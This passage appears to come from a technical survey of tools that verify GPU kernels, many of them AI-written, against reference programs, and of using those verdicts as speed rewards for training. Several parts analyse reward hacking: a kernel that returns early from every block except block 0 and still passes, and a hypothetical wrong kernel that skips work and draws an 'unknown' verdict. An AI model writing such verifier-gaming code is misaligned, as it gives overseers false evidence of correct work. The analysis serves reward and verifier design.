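- In 59.5% of 2,770 GPU programs, memory accesses did not depend on the data or on branches.
- In 52 of 76 programs from NVIDIA's CUDA software kit, threads accessed the same memory for every input.
- All 26 kernels that Sharma and colleagues checked with WEFT met all of Volta's assumptions.

The first two studies checked only memory accesses, which are one part of the definition, and about 40% of the 2,770 programs and 24 of the 76 failed that part. The WEFT kernels met the whole definition, but they came from scientific computing and specialized copying code. Driscoll and colleagues also argue that the kernels that take most of the time in machine learning are more regular than GPU programs in general. JAX, a popular framework, allows only fixed-size tensors, and programmers often specialize a kernel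 for particular dimensions to make it faster.

Kernels that sort numbers or pick the k largest fall outside the class, because their next step depends on how the numbers compare. Language models use such kernels to select the subnetworks that process each token. Volta also does not support asynchronous copies or barriers at which a thread registers its arrival and continues, so it cannot check the warp-specialized kernels that SentryWard was built for.

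### Two ways to compute a softmax

Driscoll and colleagues' main example is the pair of softmax versions from the previous section, one simple and one from FlashAttention. For four inputs and four threads, the two kernels amount to this:

```
__global__ void simple(const float* x, float* y) {
    __shared__ float s[4];
    int t = threadIdx.x;
    s[t] = expf(x[t]);
    __syncthreads();
    y[t] = s[t] / (s[0] + s[1] + s[2] + s[3]);
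}

__global__ void online(const float* x, float* y) {
    int t = threadIdx.x;
    float m = -INFINITY, d = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < 4; i++) {
        float top = fmaxf(m, x[i]);
        d = d * expf(m - top) + expf(x[i] - top);
        m = top;
    }
    y[t] = expf(x[t] - m) / d;
}
```

The simple kernel, which serves as the reference, stores all the exponentials in shared memory before adding them up. The online version reads the inputs one at a time and keeps a running maximum `m` and a running total `d`. When the maximum changes, it rescales the total to match. This lets FlashAttention process a long row in pieces without storing all of it.

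Volta runs the threads in turn, each until it reaches a barrier or finishes. In the simple kernel, thread 0 writes exp(x₀) to `s[0]` and stops at the barrier, and the other three threads do the same with their own cells. Volta then releases the barrier. Thread 0 reads all four cells and writes

y₀ = exp(x₀) / S, where S = exp(x₀) + exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + exp(x₃).

The online kernel needs no barrier, because the threads share only the input, which none of them changes. Its variables go through these values in every thread:

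| After reading | m | d |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ | x₀ | 1 |
| x₁ | M₁ = max(x₀, x₁) | d₁ = exp(x₀ − M₁) + exp(x₁ − M₁) |
| x₂ | M₂ = max(M₁, x₂) | d₂ = d₁ · exp(M₁ − M₂) + exp(x₂ − M₂) |
| x₃ | M₃ = max(M₂, x₃) | d₃ = d₂ · exp(M₂ − M₃) + exp(x₃ − M₃) |

Thread 0 returns exp(x₀ − M₃) / d₃. To compare this with the reference, Volta multiplies out the products in d₃. The intermediate maxima cancel, for example in

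exp(x₀ − M₁) · exp(M₁ − M₂) · exp(M₂ − M₃) = exp(x₀ − M₃).

The other terms simplify in the same way, so d₃ = S · exp(−M₃). The numerator is also exp(−M₃) times the reference's numerator, so the two fractions are equal. Volta repeats the comparison for the other three outputs and reports that the kernels are equivalent.

### Recording who has met at a barrier

Volta checks for data races while it executes the threads. For each memory cell, it records the last thread that wrote to the cell and the set of threads that have not synchronized with that writer at a barrier since. It keeps a similar set for each thread that has read the cell. A thread may read the cell if it wrote the current value or has synchronized with the writer since. To write to the cell, it must also have synchronized with every other thread that has read the cell.

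Suppose the barrier is removed from the simple softmax. Thread 0 then runs to the end before thread 1 starts, and reads `s[1]` along the way. When thread 1 writes to `s[1]`, Volta detects that the two threads have not synchronized since that read, and reports a race.

The sets also work for barriers that only some of the threads share. Kernels that use tensor cores need such barriers, because all 32 threads of a warp synchronize to carry out one matrix instruction while other warps do different work. If thread 0 writes a cell and then synchronizes with only thread 1, Volta removes thread 1 from the set and leaves the others in it, so thread 1 may now read the cell but thread 2 may not.

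Driscoll and colleagues state as a theorem that every race Volta reports is real, but their proof does not account for indirect ordering. Suppose thread 0 writes a cell and then synchronizes with thread 1, thread 1 then synchronizes with thread 2, and thread 2 reads the cell. The read can never come before the write, but under the rules in the paper Volta reports a race because threads 0 and 2 have not synchronized directly. This false alarm requires barriers for overlapping groups within a warp, so it cannot occur in kernels that use only whole-warp and whole-block barriers.

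Volta knows the actual values of addresses, which avoids some false alarms in other tools. In the following code, each thread stores its own number, reads it back and uses it as an address:

```
M[t] = t;
x = M[t];
M[x] = 0;
```

The race checker FaialAA does not track the value of `x`, so it reports that two threads might write to the same cell. Volta works out that x = t and accepts the code.

### Why one schedule is enough

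The argument in the section on race freedom divides a kernel into phases separated by block-wide barriers. It doesn't apply directly to warp-level barriers, because they allow different warps to be in different phases. Driscoll and colleagues instead prove a property called confluence.

Confluence means that if two schedules take a kernel from the same starting state to different states, the two runs can always continue to reach a common state. A finished run has no further steps, so any two finished runs must be in the same state. A deadlocked run has no further steps either, so if one schedule deadlocks, no other can finish. Volta also treats a detected race as a state with no further steps. It can therefore try a single schedule, and the outcome holds for all of them.

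The proof starts with two threads that can each take a step. If they use different cells, or only read, both orders lead to the same state. If one writes a cell that the other reads, the value read may depend on the order, but Volta detects a race in either order, so both orders lead to the error state. Driscoll and colleagues show that the two orders agree for every pair of possible steps, including barriers. They then extend this to whole runs by swapping neighboring steps until one schedule becomes the other. The proof assistant Agda checked this result.

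Confluence depends on the class's restrictions. If a tensor entry could determine whether a thread reaches a barrier, or which cell it writes, another schedule might lead to different steps. In a structured CTA, each thread's accesses and barriers are the same for every input, so one symbolic run checks for races across all inputs and schedules.

### Deciding whether two formulas are equal

Volta compares two formulas by putting both into a standard form. It multiplies out all products, combines exponentials and sorts the terms. For example, (exp(x) + 1)² becomes

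exp(2x) + 2·exp(x) + 1.

If the two standard forms match, the formulas are equal for every input. If not, they might still be equal, depending on the functions they contain. For example, sin²(x) + cos²(x) and 1 look different but are always equal. Driscoll and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with exponentials of polynomials.

Their theorem concerns polynomials p₁, …, pₘ and h₁, …, hₘ with real coefficients, where the h's are all different and have no constant term. If

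p₁·exp(h₁) + … + pₘ·exp(hₘ) = 0

for every input, then every p is zero. Applied to the difference between two outputs, this means that any nonzero coefficient left after sorting proves that some input makes the outputs differ. The h's must not have constant terms because exp(x + 1) and exp(x) have different exponents, but the first is just e times the second.

The proof removes one term at a time. Suppose that

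p₁·exp(x) + p₂·exp(x²) = 0

for every x. Dividing by exp(x²) gives

p₁·exp(x − x²) + p₂ = 0.

As x goes to −∞, exp(x) shrinks faster than any polynomial p₁ can grow, so p₁·exp(x) tends to zero. Then p₂ must also tend to zero, which only the zero polynomial does. This leaves p₁·exp(x) = 0, and since exp(x) is never zero, p₁ is zero too.

With more terms, the proof divides by the fastest-growing exponential and repeats the argument. The published version picks the exponent with the largest leading coefficient, which does not always grow fastest. For x² and 2x, it picks 2x, and dividing by exp(2x) leaves exp(x² − 2x), which grows. Choosing the exponent that is eventually the largest repairs the proof.

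For several variables, the proof restricts the formula to a straight line through the origin, which leaves one variable. The line x₁ = x₂ = y would not work, because the exponents x₁ and x₂ would both become y. A line in a random direction keeps different exponents different with probability 1, so the one-variable case applies. Volta never chooses a direction, because the theorem allows it to compare coefficients directly.

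The theorem does not cover everything in Volta's formulas:

- **Division.** Volta can cross-multiply, so that a/b = c/d becomes a·d = b·c. This ignores inputs for which a denominator is zero, so x²/x would count as equal to x.
- **Maximum and minimum.** Volta treats these largely as separate symbols. This is enough for softmax, where they cancel. But it cannot show that max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x, which requires considering positive and negative x separately. Driscoll and colleagues note that splitting into cases would solve this in principle.
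- **Nested exponentials.** A softmax of another softmax has exponentials inside exponentials. Volta simplifies some of these formulas, but Driscoll and colleagues do not claim that it can decide all of them.
- **Square roots and trigonometric functions.** Volta doesn't support these for unknown values. It can check attention with 64 numbers per token because √64 is the constant 8, but the usual normalization kernels take the square root of a computed variance.

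Volta's completeness proof therefore doesn't apply to the online softmax, which contains both maxima and a division, even though Volta handles this kernel successfully.

Multiplying out can also create very long formulas. A product of 30 sums, each with two different variables, expands to 2³⁰ terms, about a billion. Driscoll and colleagues say this rarely matters in machine learning, where a kernel typically adds up many products of a few factors.

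Volta's verdicts also depend on its own code being correct. Agda checked only the proof of confluence, not the program that compares formulas. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write a proof for each kernel and Lean checks every step.

### Results on real kernels

Driscoll and colleagues tested Volta on kernels by human programmers, language models and a compiler. The following times cover the symbolic execution of both kernels and the comparison of every output of one block:

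| Candidates | Output per block | Time per proof |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction tutorial, versions 2–4 | 1 number | under 0.003 s |
| Matrix multiplication tutorial, versions 2–7 | 64 × 64 | 121–129 s |
| Three FlashAttention kernels | 16 × 64 | 158–163 s |
| Four causal attention kernels | 16 × 64 | 4–12 s |
| Convolution by a language model | 128 × 128 | 46 s |
| Three matrix multiplications by Claude Code | 32 × 32 | 42–53 s |
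| Three matrix multiplications by the TileLang compiler | 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 | 4–79 s |

The reduction kernels come from a well-known NVIDIA tutorial by Mark Harris, which presents seven ways to add up numbers, each faster than the one before. Volta proved versions 2 to 4 equivalent to the first and rejected versions 5 to 7, finding a race in each within about a millisecond. These three, the fastest, are incorrect because they rely on the threads of a warp advancing together, which NVIDIA no longer guarantees. They might have passed a test on an older GPU.

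Simon Boehm's matrix multiplication tutorial starts with a kernel that reaches 1% of the speed of NVIDIA's library and ends with one that reaches 95%. The matrices have 4,096 rows and columns, so each output is a sum of 4,096 products, and a 64 by 64 tile of outputs requires 16.8 million. Volta proved all the optimized versions equivalent to the first kernel.

For attention, the reference uses a single thread, and the candidates divide the work between 128 threads. Volta spent almost all of the time comparing formulas, because those for simple and online softmax look very different before simplification. The causal kernels were much faster to check. Their references differ from the candidates only in how they apply the mask, so symbolic execution produces identical formulas for both. The attention kernels process only 16 queries and 512 earlier tokens, and comparison time grows faster than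 the length of the formulas, so these results don't show how well Volta handles much longer texts.

The convolution came from researchers at Stanford, who had a language model improve a kernel over 13 rounds until it ran about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch. The final version has 1,312 lines of PTX, compared with 463 for the simple reference. While checking it, Driscoll and colleagues found that current GPUs tolerate some invalid reads. In their example, 64 threads read from a shared array with only 48 elements, and the last 16 threads receive zeros. The program never uses these zeros, so it passes its tests, and NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer may not detect the error either. Volta rejects the program because a future GPU might not tolerate such reads.

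Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote three faster versions of a simple matrix multiplication, one of them for tensor cores. It generated and ran its own tests as it worked. Volta then proved that all three versions match the original.

A general SMT solver could have made some of these comparisons. Driscoll and colleagues ran the solver Z3 on one output formula from each of 26 benchmarks. Z3 succeeded on all 18 without exponentials and on five of the eight attention benchmarks, where the two sides were already identical. It failed on the three FlashAttention kernels that use the online softmax. It still failed when given the rule exp(x)·exp(y) = exp(x + y), and ran for more than five minutes instead of three seconds before stopping.

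Volta took about 6.4 seconds to check the first output of a FlashAttention kernel, but typically 0.09 seconds per output when it checked them all. The 64 outputs in each row share a softmax denominator, so Volta simplifies it once and reuses the result.

The evaluation gives more evidence about correct kernels than about incorrect ones. Besides the three reduction kernels, Volta found known races in five kernels from OpenMM, a library for molecular simulation, and Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's library for training language models, and found none after the developers had fixed them. None of the reported rejections was of a kernel that computed a wrong formula without a race or an invalid access. Volta detected only 9 of the 82 bugs in published libraries that Vu and Tan report.

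### One pair of blocks in one configuration

Volta compares only block 0 of the candidate with block 0 of the reference, and assumes that the other blocks behave the same way. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix multiplication with 64 by 64 tiles, it checks one of 4,096 blocks. A kernel that begins with

`if (blockIdx.x > 0 || blockIdx.y > 0) return;`

would compute that one tile correctly, leave the rest of the output unwritten and still pass. It would also be very fast, so a speed reward would strongly favor it if Volta were the only check.

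An honest mistake can also affect only blocks other than block 0. The output of the convolution has 302,500 columns, and each block computes 128 of them. That leaves 36 columns for the last block, which must not write beyond them. Volta runs only block 0, which has all 128 columns, so it never checks this case.

Checking every pair of blocks would solve both problems. At about two minutes per pair, checking the matrix multiplication would take nearly six days on one processor core. The pairs are independent, so many cores could share the work, but Driscoll and colleagues warn that models with billions of parameters might require too much computation.

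The candidate also has to divide the work between blocks in the same way as the reference, which many fast kernels don't do. For example, when a matrix multiplication has few output tiles and long sums, four blocks can each add up a quarter of the products for the same tile, and a later step combines the results. Block 0 of the candidate then holds only a quarter of each sum, so Volta cannot match it with a reference block that computes the whole sum. Even changing the tile size requires a new reference. For the kernels written by Claude Code, Driscoll and colleagues used a version of Boehm's first kernel with 32 by 32 tiles as the reference, and the candidates kept that size.

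Volta's reference must itself be a PTX kernel, so someone has to write and trust a simple kernel for each operation and tile size. If the reference contains a mistake, Volta will reject correct candidates and accept those with the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues instead use a PyTorch program as the reference, though people still have to check its description in Lean.

Finally, each proof covers one configuration. The convolution proof holds for batches of 100 images of 224 by 224 pixels, and the attention proofs hold for 512 earlier tokens. The number of earlier tokens grows with each token a language model generates, so a user would need a separate proof for every length unless the inference system pads its inputs to a few fixed sizes.

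## How many real kernels can be checked

Volta's developers chose the few dozen kernels they tested it on, so the results don't show how often a checker would succeed on kernels in ordinary use. Three other systems have been tested on larger collections. Racer compares kernels from public libraries with a reference. Dirigo compares AI-written programs with the PyTorch programs they are meant to replace. In ProofWright, language models write annotations and proofs, and conventional tools check them.

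### How Racer compares whole programs

Racer takes two programs, the tensors they share and the launch settings. Each program may consist of several kernel launches, like the block sum from the first section. Racer executes every block of every launch and compares the output tensors only at the end, so the two programs can divide the work differently. It would also catch the kernel from the previous section in which every block except the first returns immediately, because most of that kernel's output cells would still hold their unknown initial contents.

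Vu and Tan illustrate the method with a known bug in vLLM. Many language models encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers, which is called a rotary embedding. For four numbers, the model GPT-J pairs x₀ with x₁ and x₂ with x₃. vLLM used the pairing of a different model, GPT-NeoX, which puts x₀ with x₂ and x₁ with x₃. If c and s are the cosine and sine for the first pair, the first output cell should be

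c·x₀ − s·x₁,

but vLLM's kernel computes c·x₀ − s·x₂. The difference is s·(x₁ − x₂). Racer's algebra system cannot simplify this to zero, so Racer substitutes numbers. With s = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the difference is 1, and Racer reports the kernels as inequivalent.

Proving each output cell separately is slow. A simple version of the method could not finish checking a softmax with 4 rows of 64 numbers within ten minutes. Most cells of a tensor have the same formula with different inputs, so Racer proves that the candidate and the reference are equal in one cell and reuses the proof for others. In a matrix multiplication, the top-left output is the sum of all A[0, k] · B[k, 0]. Replacing row 0 of A with row 3 and column 0 of B with column 5 gives the formula for the output in row 3 and column 5. If this replacement turns the top-left formula into the new cell's formula in both the candidate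 and the reference, the proof also holds for the new cell.

For softmax, the renaming has to swap two inputs. The first output of a row is exp(x₀) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, and swapping x₀ and x₂ gives the third output because the sum stays the same. Racer compares the renamed formulas with the ones it got from executing the kernels, so a cell that the kernel treats differently, such as one at the edge of a tensor, needs its own proof.

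For one gradient kernel from a linear attention layer, Racer reused 16 proofs to cover all 8,192 output cells and finished the check in 71 seconds. Without reuse, it didn't finish in ten minutes. On 38 kernels that Racer could check with or without reuse, reuse made the whole check only about 1.6 times as fast on average, because Racer still has to execute all the threads symbolically. At the largest shapes, reuse cut the average time for comparing formulas from 18.7 to 2.1 seconds, but the execution took about 28 seconds either way.

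### Racer's results on 2,408 kernels

Vu and Tan collected 2,408 kernels from 41 public code repositories. They recorded the launch settings from real runs and checked each kernel in several configurations. This gave four groups:

- **Equivalent:** 1,698 kernels (70.5%) had a proof in at least one configuration and no sign of a bug in any other.
- **Bug candidates:** 197 kernels (8.2%) had at least one configuration with a difference, an undecided comparison, or a race or memory error.
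- **Timed out:** 14 kernels (0.6%) reached the time limit without any decision.
- **Refused:** Racer could not execute 499 kernels (20.7%).

Racer stops when it reaches something it cannot model, such as an address that depends on data, an unsupported integer operation or a thread that uses the old value returned by an atomic operation. An approximation might let it continue, but could also produce a false proof.

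The 70.5% is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. A kernel counts toward it if it is proved equivalent to a reference in just one configuration, so it may still have errors at other sizes. Some references are independent implementations, some are simple kernels that a language model drafted under the researchers' direction, and some are the same kernel in another configuration, such as a different block size. Comparing two configurations of the same kernel can reveal an error that depends on the configuration, but not one that both versions share. For example, an attention kernel in attorch uses the first attention head's data for all heads, and its versions could agree at every block size despite this error. Vu and Tan do not report how many of their proofs use each kind of reference.

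The researchers found 82 different bugs in 23 libraries, 76 of them previously unknown. At the time of the paper, the libraries' developers had fixed 29 of the new bugs and acknowledged four more, and other contributors had confirmed another eight. Racer reported 35 of the bugs as race or memory errors. The other 47 appeared in comparisons of output formulas. Algebraic simplification alone exposed one of these, substituting numbers exposed 36, and the SMT solver Z3 exposed another four. Racer left the last six undecided, and the researchers found those bugs by reading the code and the remaining formulas.

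Dividing the 82 bugs by the 197 candidates does not give the share of alarms that were correct. One bug can affect several kernels, and the 82 exclude duplicates and new findings that Vu and Tan had not reported to the developers.

They also examined which of the 82 bugs other methods would detect:

| Why ordinary tests miss the bug | Bugs | Idealized differential test | compute-sanitizer | Volta |
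|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsampled inputs | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Implicit inputs | 11 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Unchecked outputs | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Errors below tolerance | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 52 | 40 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 82 | 47 | 18 | 9 |

Vu and Tan judged whether the idealized test would expose each bug. Nobody could run this test, which tries every possible tensor, always uses a configuration that triggers the bug and compares the result with an independent reference. It would detect 40 bugs in the last category. Most of these call for better testing, because the existing tests had skipped the faulty code, contained the same mistake or left out a comparison.

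Volta's low number results more from limits on the programs it accepts than from its decision procedure. In 41 cases it stopped at an instruction it doesn't support. Four other cases involve several kernel launches, and in three more the two programs divide the work differently between blocks. One of these three is a gradient kernel in FlagGems whose first block writes four cells, while each block of the reference writes one.

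This comparison favors Racer because the sample consists only of bugs found with Racer, so it excludes any that Volta detects and Racer misses.

### Dirigo and the error hidden by GELU

Dirigo, from September 2026, picks one location in the output tensor and uses an SMT solver to search all possible inputs for one that makes the two programs differ there, whereas a differential test takes one input and compares all the outputs.

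Dirigo runs both programs and records their PyTorch operations and kernel launches. It then executes each kernel symbolically, with the thread and block numbers as variables, so one symbolic thread can represent thousands of real ones. If the real threads take different branches, Dirigo splits the symbolic thread in two. Half of the kernels in its evaluation needed at most three symbolic threads.

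Next, Dirigo works backwards from the chosen location. It finds the thread that wrote the value, then the cells that this thread read, then the threads that wrote those cells, until only inputs remain. The location and the tensor shapes are fixed, so every address along the way is a known number. The solver therefore gets a formula about real numbers, without the index arithmetic that makes general queries slow.

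The first section described an AI-written kernel whose block sum stops one round early. Biberstein and colleagues use this kernel as their main example. The reference program applies a convolution, takes the minimum over 16 channels in each of 64 rows, adds up the 64 minima, applies GELU and adds a bias b. If mₕ is the minimum in row h, the output at one location is

GELU(m₀ + m₁ + … + m₆₃) + b.

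The candidate leaves out the last round of the sum, so it computes

GELU(m₀ + m₁ + … + m₃₁) + b.

With KernelBench's random inputs, the convolution produces values around zero with a standard deviation of 0.13. The smallest of 16 such values usually lies between −0.4 and −0.1. If all the minima are −0.2, the full sum is −12.8 and the half sum is −6.4. GELU(x) is x times the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At −6.4, this probability is less than one in ten billion, so both programs return b to within 10⁻⁹.

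Exceeding the paper's tolerance of 0.01 would require a half sum above about −2.7, but the half sum never exceeded −3.7 in 400,000 sampled output values.

The solver can choose any values. If all the minima are 0.1, the sums are 6.4 and 3.2. GELU hardly changes positive numbers of this size, so the outputs differ by about 3.2. This example describes the values after the convolution, because Dirigo removes operations that both programs perform at the start. Dirigo then uses PyTorch's automatic differentiation to search for an input tensor that produces suitable values after the convolution, and confirms the difference on the complete programs.

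The same mistake affects every output location, so checking any one of them would have exposed it. Biberstein and colleagues expect most bugs in such programs to behave this way, and call this assumption the output-space hypothesis.

### Why Dirigo left 4,742 programs undecided

Biberstein and colleagues took 6,988 programs from the AI CUDA Engineer archive, which the company Sakana AI published. Language models had written the programs for KernelBench's 100 level-2 tasks, each of which combines several operations, and every program had passed KernelBench's test.

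Dirigo found errors in 600 of them (8.6%). In 374 it detected races, invalid memory accesses or misused warp instructions, and the other 226 computed wrong results. It proved 1,646 programs equivalent to their references at every output location. That leaves 4,742 programs without a final answer, for three reasons:

- **Unsupported code (1,872 programs).** These programs break one of Dirigo's assumptions, for example that the control flow doesn't depend on the data, or use an instruction it lacks. One such instruction is `__syncwarp`, a barrier for the threads of a warp.
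- **Time limits (1,175 programs).** Dirigo allowed two minutes for symbolic execution and four for the comparisons.
- **Incomplete proofs (1,695 programs).** Dirigo proved at least five locations and found no error, but did not cover the whole output.

The last number is an inference. The paper reports 3,341 programs that were correct at every location Dirigo reached, and the 1,646 complete proofs presumably belong to this group. The paper also doesn't specify which group includes the 221 cases from the section on floating point, in which the solver found a difference that Dirigo could not reproduce.

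Complete proofs take so long because an output tensor can have millions of locations. Biberstein and colleagues measured how many locations Dirigo could check in two minutes with 40 parallel threads, then used that rate to estimate how long the rest would take. They projected that 58% of the programs without a detected bug would take less than an hour and that the slowest would take seven years. They ran the complete check only on the programs projected to take less than an hour. Dirigo checks each location separately, so more processors would make the check faster, but it doesn't reuse proofs between similar locations as Racer does.

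If most bugs affect most locations, five correct locations are good evidence that a program is correct. Of the 226 programs with wrong calculations, 218 were wrong at the first location Dirigo tried, and 213 were wrong at every location it sampled. The two rarest bugs affected about 0.3% and 0.1% of the output. Dirigo found them after checking 32 and 1,289 locations, because it starts where mistakes are likely, such as the locations written by the first and last threads and at least one location for each branch. When it went through the tensor in order instead, it had not found the rarer bug after 9,083 locations.

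But these figures describe only the bugs that Dirigo found by checking a limited number of locations. A program that is wrong in one cell out of a million would probably be among the 3,341 and not count as a bug. The sample supporting the hypothesis therefore leaves out most of the possible counterexamples.

The 8.6% is also a poor estimate of how often language models write faulty kernels. The archive averages about 70 programs per task, and many are almost copies of each other. For example, 135 of the 226 wrong calculations omit, add or reorder an operation, and all 135 come from three tasks. Still, 68 of the 100 tasks had at least one faulty program. The share of faulty programs in the archive could be well above 8.6%, because some of the 4,742 undecided programs may also be faulty.

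### ProofWright's safety proofs

*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to guess invariants, where GPUVerify uses rules. As in KernelArmor, the model annotates a kernel, and VerCors checks whether the annotations prove the kernel safe.

The annotations distribute permissions for memory cells among threads. A thread needs the full permission of 1 to write to a cell and any positive fraction to read it. VerCors proves that the permissions for a cell never add up to more than 1, so while one thread can write to a cell, no other thread can read or write it, and a race is impossible. In a simple matrix multiplication, every thread gets a fraction for each cell of the two input matrices and the full permission for the one output cell it computes. For kernels with barriers, the annotations must also state how the threads exchange permissions at each barrier.

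In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one kernel for each of KernelBench's 100 level-1 tasks. ProofWright proved that 74 of these kernels have no data races or invalid memory accesses, taking about three minutes per kernel. The model relied on a guide it had compiled from worked examples and its own earlier successes. Without the guide, but with VerCors documentation and ten worked examples, it verified only 13 kernels.

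Of the 26 failures, 17 came from unstable solver behavior similar to what GPUVerify's developers encountered. In one correct kernel, a line adds four products in each iteration of a loop. VerCors could verify the line with two products but not four, although all the accesses were within bounds. A researcher completed the proof by restricting which facts the solver could use at that point. Such failures were most common when an index multiplied two variables, as in `row * N + k`. In the other nine cases, the model found no suitable permissions, or the kernel used a feature that VerCors doesn't support.

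### Equivalence for 14 kernels

To prove that a kernel also computes the right function, ProofWright translates the PyTorch reference into a definition in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. A language model then writes a second definition that resembles the CUDA code and proves in Rocq that the two agree. Finally, it turns the definition into an annotation about the kernel's output, and VerCors checks the kernel against it.

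ProofWright proved equivalence for 14 of the 100 kernels. All 14 are simple operations such as ReLU, in which each thread computes one output element independently. For three loss functions, ProofWright verified the element-wise part but not the sum that follows, because it cannot yet generate the invariants needed for that proof.

No tool checks that the VerCors annotation matches the Rocq definition. The researchers compared the two by hand for each of the 14 kernels, which can miss errors. In their paper, the Rocq definition of ReLU is (x + |x|)/2, which is correct, but the printed annotation and kernel both use x + |x|/2. For x = 2, this gives 3 instead of 2. The mistake may exist only in the printed version, but the proof would not have caught it in the real code, because VerCors would accept a kernel that matches its annotation.

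Rocq's part of the proof can also be too permissive, because the paper defines ReLU on whole numbers. A function that returns 0 for every x below 1 and x otherwise would equal ReLU on whole numbers, but at x = 0.5 it would return 0 instead of 0.5.

### Which proofs cover all sizes

Racer and Dirigo fix the tensor shapes before they start, while VerCors can leave them as variables. The annotation for one of the 14 kernels specifies that every thread with a number below `size` writes the correct value, so the proof covers arrays of any length. The 74 safety proofs also treat sizes as variables, but each holds only under the conditions that the model wrote for that kernel. Some of these conditions fix launch settings, such as 256 threads per block. The researchers checked that the conditions could be met, but not that they were as general as possible.

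A sigmoid kernel in the paper shows why these conditions matter. It processes four numbers at a time and leaves any remainder, at most three numbers, to the first thread of each block. With B threads per block, the first thread of block 1 starts B places into this remainder. Chatterjee and colleagues report a race for any length that isn't a multiple of four. In the code they print, however, two blocks write to the same cell only if B is 1 or 2, because with three or more threads per block, block 0 handles the whole remainder. A proof for all launch settings would therefore fail, but it would succeed with the condition B ≥ 3.

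In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) get general proofs for a wider range of operations by having language models write new kernels together with their specifications and proofs. The models write in a language called Kuiper, which is then translated into CUDA. This produced verified kernels for all 100 level-1 tasks, including matrix multiplications, convolutions and sums. Most of the proofs treat numbers as exact reals, and only 14 kernels (22 according to the paper's appendix) have a proof of exact floating-point results. A few technical lemmas still lack proofs.

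The models could reuse verified components and choose designs that were easy to prove, so the 100 out of 100 is not a success rate for checking existing code. People also designed parts of the library and reviewed every solution. The kernels are still slower than hand-optimized CUDA.

### Why the percentages cannot be compared

The following table also includes *SentryWard*, whose results appeared in the section on asynchronous copies.

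| System | Sample | Verified | What "verified" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racer | 2,408 kernels from public repositories | 1,698 (70.5%) | Equal to a reference over the reals in at least one configuration, with no sign of a bug in the others |
| Dirigo | 6,988 AI-written programs that had passed a test | 1,646 (23.6%) | Equal to the PyTorch reference over the reals at every output location, for one set of shapes |
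| ProofWright, safety | 100 AI-written kernels for single operations | 74 (74%) | No data races or invalid accesses, for all sizes and launch settings that meet the stated conditions |
| ProofWright, equivalence | The same 100 kernels | 14 (14%) | Safe and equal to the PyTorch reference, with one step checked by hand |
| SentryWard | 189 configurations of kernels for Blackwell GPUs | 105 (55.6%) | No synchronization or memory errors and, where there was a reference, equal to it over the reals in that configuration |

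The share of kernels that can be checked depends heavily on the property being proved. ProofWright proved safety five times as often as equivalence on the same kernels, and its two rows are the only ones that share a sample. Results for safety alone also vary widely with the sample and the list of possible errors. KernelArmor, whose checks include integer overflow and misaligned access, proved only 11.4% of its kernels safe.

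A reported success rate can depend as much on the counting rule as on the tool. Dirigo's result would be 47.8% instead of 23.6% if every program with at least five correct locations and no detected error were counted. In Racer's results, a kernel is counted as a success if at least one configuration succeeds, while in SentryWard's each configuration is counted separately. A kernel that works in three of four configurations would therefore be a success under Racer's rule and a 75% success rate under SentryWard's. The time limits also differ, from a few minutes per program to an hour on 40 threads.

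The samples also differ in difficulty. Many library kernels perform a single standard operation, and their developers had usually tested them against PyTorch. Dirigo's programs combine several operations, but many are near-copies of one another, so a single unsupported feature can rule out dozens. SentryWard's kernels rely on asynchronous copies and barriers that are among the hardest features to model.

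A fair comparison would run all the systems on the same kernels, with the same references and time limits. Only partial attempts exist so far. Vu and Tan's test of Volta covers 82 bugs and no correct kernels. Biberstein and colleagues wanted to compare Dirigo with Volta on the AI CUDA Engineer archive, but could not get Volta's code. They estimated that even if Volta could accept single PyTorch operations as references, it would apply to only about 242 of the 6,988 programs, because most of the others merge several operations into one kernel or leave some operations to PyTorch.

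## Using an equivalence verdict as a speed reward

Several of the speed rewards listed in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) give incorrect code zero or a penalty, and give correct code more the faster it runs. An equivalence checker could run after the usual tests, and its verdict would then set the reward:

- If the verdict is "equivalent", the model earns the measured speedup.
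- If it is "inequivalent", the model earns nothing.
- If it is "unknown", the model earns an amount that the designer of the training run has to choose.

The speed reward also needs an upper limit. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) uses a reward that grows with the base-2 logarithm of the speedup over a CPU version and stops growing at 16×, so a 1,000-fold speedup gets no more than a 16-fold one. The limit makes sense even when a proof is required, because the measured time can be wrong.

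### How much to pay for "unknown"

The 6,988 AI-written programs that Biberstein and colleagues checked with Dirigo had all passed KernelBench's test. Dirigo proved 1,646 of them equivalent, found errors in 600 and left 4,742 undecided. A reward could treat the undecided programs in three ways:

| Payment for "unknown" | Programs paid in full | Programs paid less | Programs not paid |
|---|---|---|---|
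| Nothing | 1,646 | 0 | 5,342 |
| The full speedup, because the tests passed | 6,388 | 0 | 600 |
| A reduced amount | 1,646 | 4,742 | 600 |

A reward given only for proofs would therefore go to about 24% of the programs that passed the test. Giving undecided programs the full reward as well would raise that share to 91%, but it would include an unknown number of faulty programs.

Of the 3,941 programs that Dirigo could analyze at several output locations or found faulty, 15% were faulty. If the same share of the 3,047 unsupported or timed-out programs is faulty, roughly 460 faulty programs would still earn the full reward. With the test alone, those programs and the 600 that Dirigo caught would all have been rewarded, so adding Dirigo would prevent rewards for a little over half of the faulty programs.

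### What each choice teaches the model

Suppose a model can write three kinds of kernel for the same task:

- Kernel A is correct, simple and 1.5 times as fast as the reference. The checker proves it equivalent 90% of the time.
- Kernel B is correct and 3 times as fast, but it uses features that the checker handles badly. The checker proves it equivalent 20% of the time.
- Kernel C is wrong and 4 times as fast because it skips most of the work. It passes the tests and contains an unsupported instruction, so the verdict is always "unknown".

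The average reward for each kernel depends on the payment for "unknown":

| Payment for "unknown" | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0 |
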